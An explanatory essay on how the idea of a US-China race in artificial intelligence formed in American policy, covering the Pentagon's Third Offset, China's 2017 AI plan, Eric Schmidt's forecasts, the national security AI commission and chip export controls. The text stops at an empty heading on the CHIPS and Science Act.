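# The idea of an AI race with China in the United States: how it formed, who promotes it, and what the public thinks

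## What does it mean to say the United States is in an AI race with China?

The AI race is the idea that the United States and China are competing for leadership in artificial intelligence and that one of them will win. Many American officials, technology executives and policy analysts have talked in these terms since about 2017, and the federal government now plans on that basis. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The administration predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap economic and military benefits (reprinted in the Center for a New American Security's *Noteworthy*, 2025). It compared the contest to the space race.

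Frontier models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the best ones, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are some months behind. Training and running these models takes huge numbers of advanced chips. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the leading chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Huawei leads China's effort to make its own. US export controls restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. "Compute" means the computing power available to a company or country.

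The opening of the Action Plan runs together three claims:

1. China is competing for the same prize as the United States.
2. The winner will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. The United States should therefore adopt a particular policy, for example lighter regulation of AI companies or tighter limits on chip sales.

The claims behind the idea of a race need different kinds of evidence. Judging whether China is pursuing the same goal as the United States means looking at Chinese plans and spending. Whether a lead lasts depends on how fast the technology spreads. Neither claim justifies a policy without evidence that the policy would help.

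Many people who know the subject well accept only part of the idea of a race. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, doubts that the two countries want the same thing. In the Brookings podcast discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), he described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled," meaning that it is keen to put AI into factories and hospitals but much less interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, accepts that the countries are rivals and wants the United States to come out ahead. "I am a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage," he writes, using a term for a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals.

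In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) likewise argue that an American lead is worth having, but no more than a lead in any other competitive industry. Their main reason is that knowledge leaks to rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods, but DeepSeek released a rival model four months later. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, and that AI able to improve itself might keep its owner ahead. How long a lead would last is therefore uncertain, and may well differ between chips and models.

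Someone can also accept that the rivalry is real and the lead is valuable but still reject the policy, as the blogger Scott Alexander does in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. His estimate is rough and doesn't cover a pause by the United States alone, but anyone who says that safety rules will lose the race should give an estimate too.

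In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) argues that the case for deregulating AI because of the race requires three assumptions to hold: that a lead lasts, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that faster innovation helps national security more than the loss of oversight harms it. Abiri argues that none of them holds, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race but still see a case for industrial policy on energy and chipmaking.

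### What would count as winning

"Build a bomb before Hitler" was an easy goal to understand, as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* observes, and nobody has offered an equally clear one for AI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND list five separate contests: innovation, military use, use across the economy, control of the world's AI infrastructure, and a race to the bottom on safety that both countries should want to avoid. Most of the American debate about the race with China concerns three ideas of what the winner would gain.

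In the **military race**, the two countries compete for better weapons, intelligence and command systems. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, took this view when he ordered AI into a range of military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote his reasoning that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match its users' goals. Winning would mean having forces that could deter or defeat China's, and that advantage would have to be renewed every year. This view leads to policies that concern the Pentagon more than the AI laboratories. Kahl and Mitre complain that national security agencies buy slowly and lack early access to the newest models, while the Chinese state obliges companies to share technology with the armed forces. If the Pentagon could not use the best American models, the United States would be losing this race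 even with OpenAI and Google ahead on every test.

The **market race** is about whose chips, models and standards the world uses. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, as saying in an interview that "the metric is market share." David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told a conference in June 2025 that if American technology made up 80 percent of global compute in five years, "that means that we won," according to MeriTalk. Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the small units of text that models process, though nobody has a good way to count them on Chinese systems. This version of the race calls for export promotion, cheap finance for data centers in developing countries, and good American models that anyone can download.

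Vivek Chilukuri, one of the CNAS commentators, saw a tension between announcing a bid for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already worry about depending on US cloud companies.

In the **AGI race**, the goal is to be first to build AGI and then superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known statement of this view in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, where he wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more cautious case in a passage quoted by 404 Media, writing that a temporary lead might become a durable one because AI systems can help to make smarter AI systems. On this view, the United States should build up computing power at home, keep it from China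 and protect its laboratories from theft.

It is unclear when a race to AGI would end, even though this version of the race seems to have the clearest finish line. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who took part in the Brookings discussion with Chan, remarked that no memo will arrive on the day someone reaches AGI, and that one could argue a form of it already exists. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that if the United States reached AGI a year or two before China, it could only watch China catch up unless it was prepared to stop China from finishing. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) rejects the sprint to AGI and instead proposes a "diffusion marathon", in which the country that spreads AI most widely comes out ahead.

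### The same race, opposite policies: chip sales

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, to customers in China. Whether that helped or hurt the United States depends largely on which race one means.

For someone who sees the race as one to AGI, selling the chips hurt the United States, because compute is the main thing Chinese laboratories lack and every chip sold gives them more. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pairs export controls to hold down China's compute with investment at home to increase America's. Amodei told a Washington conference in September 2025 that selling such chips was "mortgaging our future as a country", as Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported. The sales would also hurt the United States in a military race if the chips reached China's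 armed forces, though Nvidia has said that the Chinese military has not bought them.

If the race is for market share, the United States has reason to sell chips to China. Each sale adds to the American share, and Krishnan argues that it also takes revenue from Huawei and so slows Huawei's progress. The Brookings commentary *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends letting Nvidia and AMD sell China highly capable chips, though not the best, to weaken China's incentive to perfect its own. The recommendation reflects a fear that Huawei might one day offer the world a complete alternative to American technology.

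However, people's idea of the race doesn't always determine which policy they support. Amodei has also opposed chip sales on market grounds, arguing that American chips improve Chinese models, which then compete with American ones for users worldwide. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) calls the sales a mistaken bet that hardware will create loyalty to American software. Sacks wanted the United States to have both a dominant share of the world market and a large lead over China in compute. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) tries to reconcile these aims by asking the government to protect America's lead in total compute, instead of merely keeping China's chips a generation behind.

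This debate rests on a factual dispute over whether selling chips to China helps its model builders more than it hurts its chipmakers. The H200 decision has not yet settled that dispute, because few of the chips have sold. Beijing limited imports to protect its own industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

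The argument over AI export controls has continued. When China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September 2026, the Senate's top Democrat, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Industry groups were lobbying against the bills that Schumer supported, arguing that the bills would hand AI supremacy to competitors. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports both statements. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that in early December Congress was still weighing bills to put location trackers on some chips and to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

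### Race framing and the arms-race label

In social science, framing an issue means emphasizing some of its features in a way that suggests what the problem is and what should be done about it. The race idea frames AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. It emphasizes speed and rank over the trade between the two countries, the dangers they share and the question of what the technology is for. In this framing, the problem is that America may fall behind, and the natural remedy is to go faster.

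An episode from July 2026 shows how much interpretation the race frame adds to the facts. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, took first place in a public ranking of how well models write code for websites. Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) connects his warning to his campaign for a hands-off approach to AI companies. But the ranking did not address regulation, and a supporter of export controls could have cited it as proof that China had too many American chips.

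Edelman thinks this is typical, and that in the United States the race is mostly "a rationalization of policy" after the fact. Edelman may be right, but a frame can be convenient for the people who use it and still be accurate. Only evidence about China and the technology can show whether this one is accurate.

"Arms race" is a more specific and more disputed label. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, has said that the United States cannot lose "the AI arms race". In international relations, an arms race is a build-up of weapons by rival states, each responding to the other. AI fits this definition awkwardly because it is a general-purpose technology. The same model can be used to plan a strike, draft a contract or help find a drug. Private companies also do most of the American spending, for commercial reasons. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion for AI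 in 2026, by Brookings' count. A cloud company that doubles its data centers may just have more customers. Scholars have objected to the label for years, and Abiri cites half a dozen of them. The term does fit some uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and tools for cyberattack, where each military watches the other.

An arms race also differs from a race with a finish line, though American officials tend to mix the two. The space race of the 1960s had a finish line, the Moon landing, after which both sides could slow down. In the nuclear arms race, which had no finish line, the American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, according to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, and decades of costly stalemate followed.

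Whether the race has a finish line matters for policy. If it does, it can make sense to move as fast as possible and put off other concerns. An arms race has no end, so those concerns would be put off indefinitely. Both sides may gain from agreed limits, since each side's effort gives the other a reason to try harder. Arbel and Tokson fear that talk of a race could produce a real one in this way. They add that the only lasting victory in a military race would be to disable the rival permanently, by conquest or the threat of annihilation. Kahl and Mitre want the United States to win, but still recommend limited cooperation with China on safety, modelled on the nuclear guardrails of the Cold War.

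### Leaders and the public

"America believes it is in a race" can mean either that elites (officials, legislators, executives, investors and policy analysts) broadly agree that it is, or that the American public thinks so.

The evidence for an elite consensus is what elites say, sign, fund and vote for, and it is strongest when people with opposed interests agree. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a bill on tracking advanced chips. The members agreed on the measure but may have had different reasons, with some thinking of Chinese missiles and others of smuggling. After its conference in September 2025, Axios concluded that leaders in government and business agreed only that the United States must win. The speakers disagreed about chip sales and regulation. Axios called the race "an all-purpose card" that could support almost any position. One conference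 in Washington is a small sample, but the fight over the H200 shows the same pattern.

None of this is evidence about public opinion, which has to be measured with surveys of representative samples. The wording of the questions matters a great deal. People can say that America should lead China in AI without giving anything up. A trade-off question, which makes them choose between staying ahead and something else they value, such as safety, reveals more. So does an open question about AI that doesn't mention China, because it shows whether people think of the race unprompted.

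## Where did the idea come from?

American defense officials were preparing for a technological contest with China by 2014, about three years before talk of an AI race became common. They feared the United States was losing its military edge and hoped AI would help restore it.

### The Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy

In 2014 the long American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan seemed to be winding down. While the United States was fighting them, China and Russia had built long-range missiles and air defenses that would make it much harder for American forces to operate in Asia or Europe. Robert Work, who became deputy secretary of defense that year, led an effort to offset those gains with new technology, which the Pentagon called the Third Offset Strategy. The name recalled two Cold War efforts to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger forces, with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with stealth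 aircraft and precision-guided weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody knows whether those efforts would have worked, because the Soviet bloc never invaded.

Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) quoted Work as expecting AI and autonomous machines to bring "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". Some of his allies, and at times Work himself, cared less about the particular technology than about giving American forces an advantage.

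The strategy also changed whom the Pentagon was preparing to fight. Gentile and colleagues write that in 2014 it was still "somewhat heretical" to call China or Russia a strategic competitor. Work wanted the government to stop treating the two countries as potential partners, and he set up a panel and a group called the Breakfast Club to push his ideas through the department. By 2018 many of them were in the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main planning document. Gentile and colleagues think Work's campaign contributed significantly to the change, though it may not have been the direct cause.

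Work himself doubted that a military advantage in AI would last. In remarks reported by Breaking Defense, he warned that China and Russia could exploit the same advances, because private companies were driving the technology and software crosses borders easily.

In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese military writings, Elsa Kania (2017) found that researchers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had closely tracked the Third Offset and worried about a "technological surprise attack". This American effort to stay ahead of China gave Chinese officers a reason to want military AI of their own.

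### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Two years earlier, people had expected this to take another decade. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie, the world's top player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The authorities blocked live video of the match.

Kania reports that Lee Sedol's defeat led to high-level seminars in the PLA. One Chinese commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy. Influential PLA strategists concluded that AI might one day help make decisions in war.

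Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told the New York Times that the Go defeats had contributed to the national AI plan of July 2017, according to Quartz. The Times called the Ke Jie match "a sort of Sputnik moment for China" in a report that AI Business reprinted as *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*. Sputnik was the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States and led it to found NASA.

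The comparison stuck, but it probably overstates AlphaGo's importance. The professors were unnamed, and China was already interested in AI. In 2015, Baidu's chief executive called for a national "China Brain" project, and a government plan that May promoted robotics and intelligent manufacturing. According to a Hoover Institution essay, the first American steps toward a national AI strategy, in 2016, also seem to have made Beijing fear falling behind. Americans nevertheless simplified the story as they retold it. In a version from Harvard's Belfer Center, it all started when President Xi Jinping responded to the defeat of the world's best Go player by declaring that China had to lead in AI. If that player was Ke Jie, the timing makes this account doubtful, because the State Council finished its long plan only about six weeks after the match.

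Google owned the program that won at Go, so Americans worried about China's response rather than the result. Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said the most interesting thing about Wuzhen was that all of China's top computer scientists had turned up. He concluded that China would use the technology for both business and war.

### China's plan of July 2017

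On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan as a notice to provincial governments and ministries. One English version, the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), includes the instruction "please carefully implement". The goals below come from the better-known version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

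| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "In step with globally advanced levels" | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | First AI laws, and a capacity to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading; China "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) | A fuller set of laws and ethical norms |

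None of these goals mentions the United States, but the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted a "first-mover advantage" for China. It also asked civilian and military researchers to share their work, so that AI could support command decisions, war-gaming and weapons.

Much of the plan deals with problems at home. The State Council hoped that AI would help with medical care, an aging population, pollution and the courts, and that monitoring shifts in the public mood would help maintain "social stability". The council also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

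The specialists Kania, Rogier Creemers, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster translated the plan within twelve days of its release. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research institute, later republished their translation in its *In Their Own Words* series. The translators also wrote an analysis, *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), which reached rather different conclusions.

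Creemers thought the plan was "not a moonshot", because it lacked a single clear objective. He compared it to a list for Santa, with some passages included only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. He expected substantial funding to follow. He thought China's leaders were mainly trying to solve problems at home, and that it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination. Triolo and Webster thought the science ministry was losing influence and was hoping that AI would keep it relevant. They doubted that officials would lead China's AI development, since private companies had the data and could pay for the talent.

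Kania was more worried. She saw a detailed agenda with significant funding behind it, and thought China might surpass the United States.

Later evidence supported parts of both readings. The industry ministry followed up in December 2017 with a three-year action plan with concrete measures of progress (available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*). But Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, noted that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, so the state was partly trying to catch up with its own companies.

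Few of these qualifications reached a wider American audience. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) said that China would catch up with the United States in AI research by 2020. That was a fair reading of "globally advanced levels", but the headline was a poor description of a plan for industry and public services. The article also predicted that China would spend much more on AI research than the United States, while the Trump administration was trying to cut science budgets.

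Some people in the military and Silicon Valley were not alarmed and scoffed that China could only copy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*. The article took China's ambitions seriously, but it wrongly said that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025. The State Council had set that goal for 2030.

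### Putin's remark

On September 1, 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that AI offered colossal opportunities but also posed dangers that were hard to foresee. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," he added. The Associated Press (2017) reported that he also said a monopoly on AI would be "strongly undesirable" and that Russia would share its know-how with other countries.

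American writers on security mostly remembered Putin's sentence about ruling the world. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) opens with it and credits him with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), quoted it in his preface to Kania's report, just after mentioning China's plan, but left out Putin's offer to share.

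### Eric Schmidt's dates

Schmidt summarized the Chinese plan in November 2017, when Scharre interviewed him at a CNAS conference on AI and security. Besides his post at Alphabet, Schmidt chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. "By 2020 they will have caught up," he said in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). He said China would be better than the United States by 2025 and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030.

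Schmidt was describing China's goals, and he exaggerated them. The State Council had aimed to reach a world-leading level in "some technologies and applications" by 2025, a much narrower goal than being better than the United States. Asked by an audience member for his own forecast, Schmidt gave a milder one. He said that America would keep its lead for the next five years while China caught up extremely quickly, and that the two might then be at about the same level.

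Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented the bolder summary as Schmidt's prediction. A State Department official at the conference had already gone further and told Schmidt that he had said China would be ahead by 2020.

The 2025 prediction was wrong. In 2025 and 2026, American companies still built the best frontier models, and the United States had far more computing power than China. Schmidt's forecast of possible parity by about 2022 was also too early, though he was right that China would catch up quickly, as DeepSeek's rival to o1 showed.

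The common expectation that China would outspend the United States proved less accurate. One questioner at the conference thought China could invest "orders of magnitude" more. By 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised a total of about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

The plan's actual goal for 2025 was easier to meet. The State Council already claimed in 2017 that China led the world in voice and visual recognition, and Chinese teams had dominated ImageNet, the best-known computer vision contest, in 2016 and 2017. The State Council also admitted in the plan that China was weak in high-end chips, and this weakness was still holding Chinese developers back nine years later.

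Schmidt wanted the United States to treat China's plan as its own Sputnik moment. He asked for a national AI strategy, more money for basic research and visas for foreign scientists, including Iranians, whom he said he wanted to hire for Google. He did not ask for a crackdown on China. He challenged a questioner who spoke of an "arms race", and he doubted that export limits would work, because AI had no equivalent of the fissile material needed for a bomb. The NSCAI, the congressional commission on AI that he later chaired, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

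### *Battlefield Singularity*

Later that November CNAS published Kania's report on the PLA. She wrote that the PLA expected AI to become as important to war as information technology already was. Some Chinese thinkers foresaw a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. Commanders would then have to supervise machines without taking part in each decision. Kania thought the PLA might be more willing than the American military to accept this. She also wrote that the PLA hoped to benefit from civilian companies such as iFlytek, a speech recognition firm licensed to do business with the military since 2014.

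Kania was careful about how much this proved. She worked from public documents, and found that the PLA was still at an early stage of speculation and experiment and apparently had no formal AI strategy. Its officers disagreed with one another, and their habit of centralizing command might make them reluctant to trust machines. She cited LinkedIn data showing 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China, though LinkedIn may well miss many Chinese workers. She wanted a long-term American strategy and steps to reduce the risk of a destabilizing arms race.

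The defense press made the report sound much more certain. Shephard Media's *China's AI revolution threatens US* described a rise that "could effectively destroy the American military by 2030". The same week, Work, who had left the Pentagon, said the United States faced its own "Sputnik moment". CNN reported his remarks under the headline *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (Cohen, 2017).

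Much of the early American case came from a small group of people who knew one another's work. Kania helped translate the plan and wrote the report on the PLA, Scharre introduced her report and interviewed Schmidt, and Work was present when Schmidt spoke. So when the same warning appeared in several places, it was not always independent confirmation. They were well informed, though, and Kania in particular had read the Chinese sources.

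### Two early sales pitches

Companies with a commercial interest soon took up the theme. Booz Allen, a consultancy and defense contractor, and the think tank CSIS put their names to a sponsored article in The Atlantic, an advertisement written like journalism. It said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Transformer cites the article as an early example of the race story and dates American fears of losing to 2017, which is right for the public debate, though Work had been making the military case for three years by then.

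According to a New Yorker investigation summarized by Futurism, Sam Altman of OpenAI repeatedly told American intelligence officials in private, beginning in 2017, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026) adds, in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project.

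The account appeared about nine years after the first of these conversations, and its judgment of Altman's motive is one official's opinion. Still, the plan China had published that July was nothing like a Manhattan Project. It covered farms, hospitals, factories and the armed forces, and relied on private companies for much of the work. Altman was making an early version of the argument that the United States and China are racing to build AGI, at a time when most Americans who worried about Chinese AI were thinking of weapons and industry.

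### *AI Superpowers*

Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, made the economic case to a general audience. Lee had been an executive at Apple and Microsoft and had run Google's business in China before starting a venture capital fund in Beijing. The book opens with AlphaGo. In an extract published by the Asia Society, Lee recalls that people in the district known as China's Silicon Valley took the program's victories over Ke Jie as "both a challenge and an inspiration".

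Lee argued that the hardest discoveries in deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo, had already happened. What remained was to apply them to banking, medicine, transport and so on. This work needed large numbers of competent engineers more than a few brilliant scientists, which suited China. He went on to describe three other Chinese advantages:

- **Data.** Deep learning systems improve with more examples. China had a vast online population and looser privacy rules, so its companies could collect more of them. "If data is the new oil, then China is the new Saudi Arabia," Lee wrote.
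- **Entrepreneurs.** Chinese founders had come through a brutal market in which rivals freely copied one another's products. Lee thought this had made them faster and more aggressive than Americans, and readier to run every part of a business themselves.
- **State support.** The government put money into AI and raised its status.

Investment figures seemed to support Lee's argument, which was mostly about the market race. China accounted for 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, passing the United States for the first time, according to Newsweek (2019). Lee invested in Chinese start-ups, so he stood to gain if people believed him, but he also knew the companies firsthand.

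Triolo and Webster had pointed out a weakness in the argument about data in 2017. Much data is tied to a language, a culture or a place, so a system that understands Chinese superbly may be of little use elsewhere. Reviewers in *Foreign Affairs* made a similar objection and accused Lee of zero-sum thinking. Lee also assumed too quickly that the big discoveries were over. The language models that later came to dominate AI needed new research, as well as huge numbers of advanced chips, which China struggled to get.

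Even so, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, recommended the book for Politico's 2018 reading list. Mark Zuckerberg had warned senators about Chinese competition that April, and Congress had created the NSCAI in August.

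## How did it become government policy?

Between 2018 and 2022, the idea of a race with China spread from conferences and books into American law, in large part through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created the commission in August 2018 in its annual defense bill, and asked it how AI could serve national security and how the United States could keep its technological advantage. The commission had an estimated budget of $5 million a year and a staff of 26, according to *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (Simonite, 2021).

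### A commission that drafted laws

Eric Schmidt chaired the commission and Robert Work was vice chair, so two of the people who had done most to start the American debate now led the official inquiry. Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon chose two and the Commerce Department one. A Republican, Mac Thornberry, nominated Schmidt, and a Democrat, Jack Reed, nominated Work, according to the NSCAI's list of members.

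Four of the commissioners were executives at companies that sell cloud computing: Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google and Safra Catz of Oracle. Inside Defense reported that Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist, sat on technical advisory boards at Google and the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Others, including Jason Matheny of Georgetown University, came from universities and research institutes.

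The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) began sending recommendations to Congress in 2019, before publishing its *Final Report*. It wrote many of them as draft bills and executive orders, which a legislator or president could adopt with little extra work. The *Final Report* acknowledges that government agencies lent staff to the commission and that congressional aides worked closely with it.

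The commission led by Schmidt and Work could get its proposals into law through the defense bill that Congress passes every year, because a provision inside it doesn't have to win a vote of its own. In December 2020 a House member told colleagues that the latest bill included a number of the commission's provisions, according to the Congressional Record (2020). The bill became law in January 2021, two months before the commission finished its main report. It also contained the National AI Initiative Act, which set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research.

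### The final report

The commissioners unanimously approved their final report and sent it to Congress and the president on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report was about 750 pages long.

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They called China an equal in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications. In the executive summary of the NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade "if current trends do not change". That meant by about 2031, six years later than the date Schmidt had given in 2017.

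The commissioners saw the contest as partly military and partly economic. They expected AI tools to be "weapons of first resort" in future wars and wanted the Pentagon to be ready for them by 2025. They also called the contest a competition over values, citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. They did not mention AGI in the executive summary. They wrote that the race for AI supremacy was "not like the space race to the moon", whereas the Trump administration compared the two four years later.

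The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wanted the United States to win, but it did not want to cut China off. It proposed talks with rivals about how AI might destabilize a crisis, and asked the United States to seek promises from Russia and China that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. In its report's chapter on technology protection, the commission argued against severing most research ties with China, partly because 85 to 90 percent of Chinese doctoral students at American universities stayed in the country after graduating.

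Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they proposed for AI research "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They compared this spending to the interstate highways, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or about $96 billion in 2021 dollars. They thought the government's most obvious weakness in AI was its shortage of skilled people. To address this, they proposed a Digital Service Academy, which would train civilian technologists as seriously as the armed forces train officers, and a reserve corps of experts from industry and universities.

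They worried that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They argued that the United States should build its own factories and stay at least two generations ahead of China. A generation is a step to smaller, more efficient circuits and usually takes two or three years.

| Proposal in 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Civilian AI research: from about $1 billion a year to $32 billion by 2026 | About $3.3 billion in 2025, when the target was $16 billion |
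| Pentagon AI research: from about $1.5 billion a year to $8 billion by 2025 | The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024 |
| Chip factories: perhaps $35 billion, plus a tax credit | $39 billion in subsidies and a 25 percent tax credit, in 2022 |
| Advanced chipmaking machines: deny them to China, together with the Netherlands and Japan | American controls in October 2022, Dutch and Japanese controls in 2023 |
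| Top AI chips: let companies sell them to China, but make sellers report sales and certify that buyers will not use them for abuses such as mass surveillance | A ban on selling the most powerful chips to China, in October 2022 |
| Immigration: easier visas and green cards for skilled workers | Congress left this out of the 2022 chips law |

Research funding fell furthest short, according to figures in CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* and in Transformer. The gap remains under any plausible way of counting, although the Pentagon numbers are not strictly comparable. Transformer puts the department's 2021 request at only $800 million, and the commission warned that its estimates of military spending had wide margins of error.

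American companies have kept their lead mostly with private money. CSIS puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* had warned that a passive approach leaning too heavily on private companies "will not win this strategic competition". It also called for public money because commercial priorities were narrowing AI research to a single discipline, machine learning, a problem that the growth in private investment has not addressed.

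It is unclear how many of the recommendations became law. The newsletter article *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), citing WIRED, says that Congress wrote them into more than 190 laws in 2021. That cannot be right, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year. The figure may count separate provisions, or bills that had not yet passed.

### From the commission to the White House

The commission closed on October 1, 2021. That month Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue its work, and Ylli Bajraktari, who had run the commission's staff, became its president. SCSP is privately funded, and much of the money is Schmidt's own. He modelled it on a project that the Rockefeller family funded in the 1950s to study American strategy in the Cold War. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, sees the change from NSCAI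 to SCSP as one way that talk of a race became institutional. SCSP gave Schmidt and Bajraktari a permanent platform that, unlike the commission, did not have to answer records requests or hold public meetings.

A second group went into government. In 2019 Matheny had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown, with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. CSET's researchers studied how chips are made and who controls each step. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* explained that China depended entirely on the United States and its allies for advanced commercial chips. The researchers found that this dependence gave Washington a way to control who got the chips.

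When Joe Biden became president in 2021, Matheny moved to the White House, as did Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had also worked at CSET. Of the three, only Matheny had been an NSCAI commissioner. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* describes a breakfast at which he and Chhabra told Alan Estevez, the new head of export controls at the Commerce Department, that they were planning something big and would need his help. Over the next six months, they and their colleagues remade American policy on selling chips to China.

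Estevez told WIRED that he and Chhabra "argued all the time" about how broad the restrictions should be, but hardly at all about whether to constrain China. Scholars commonly join new administrations, but WIRED described it as much rarer for the government to act on their ideas so quickly.

Both men stayed close to the subject in their later jobs. Matheny left in 2022 to run RAND. Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic, whose chief executive is among the best-known supporters of strict chip controls.

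### The CHIPS and Science Act

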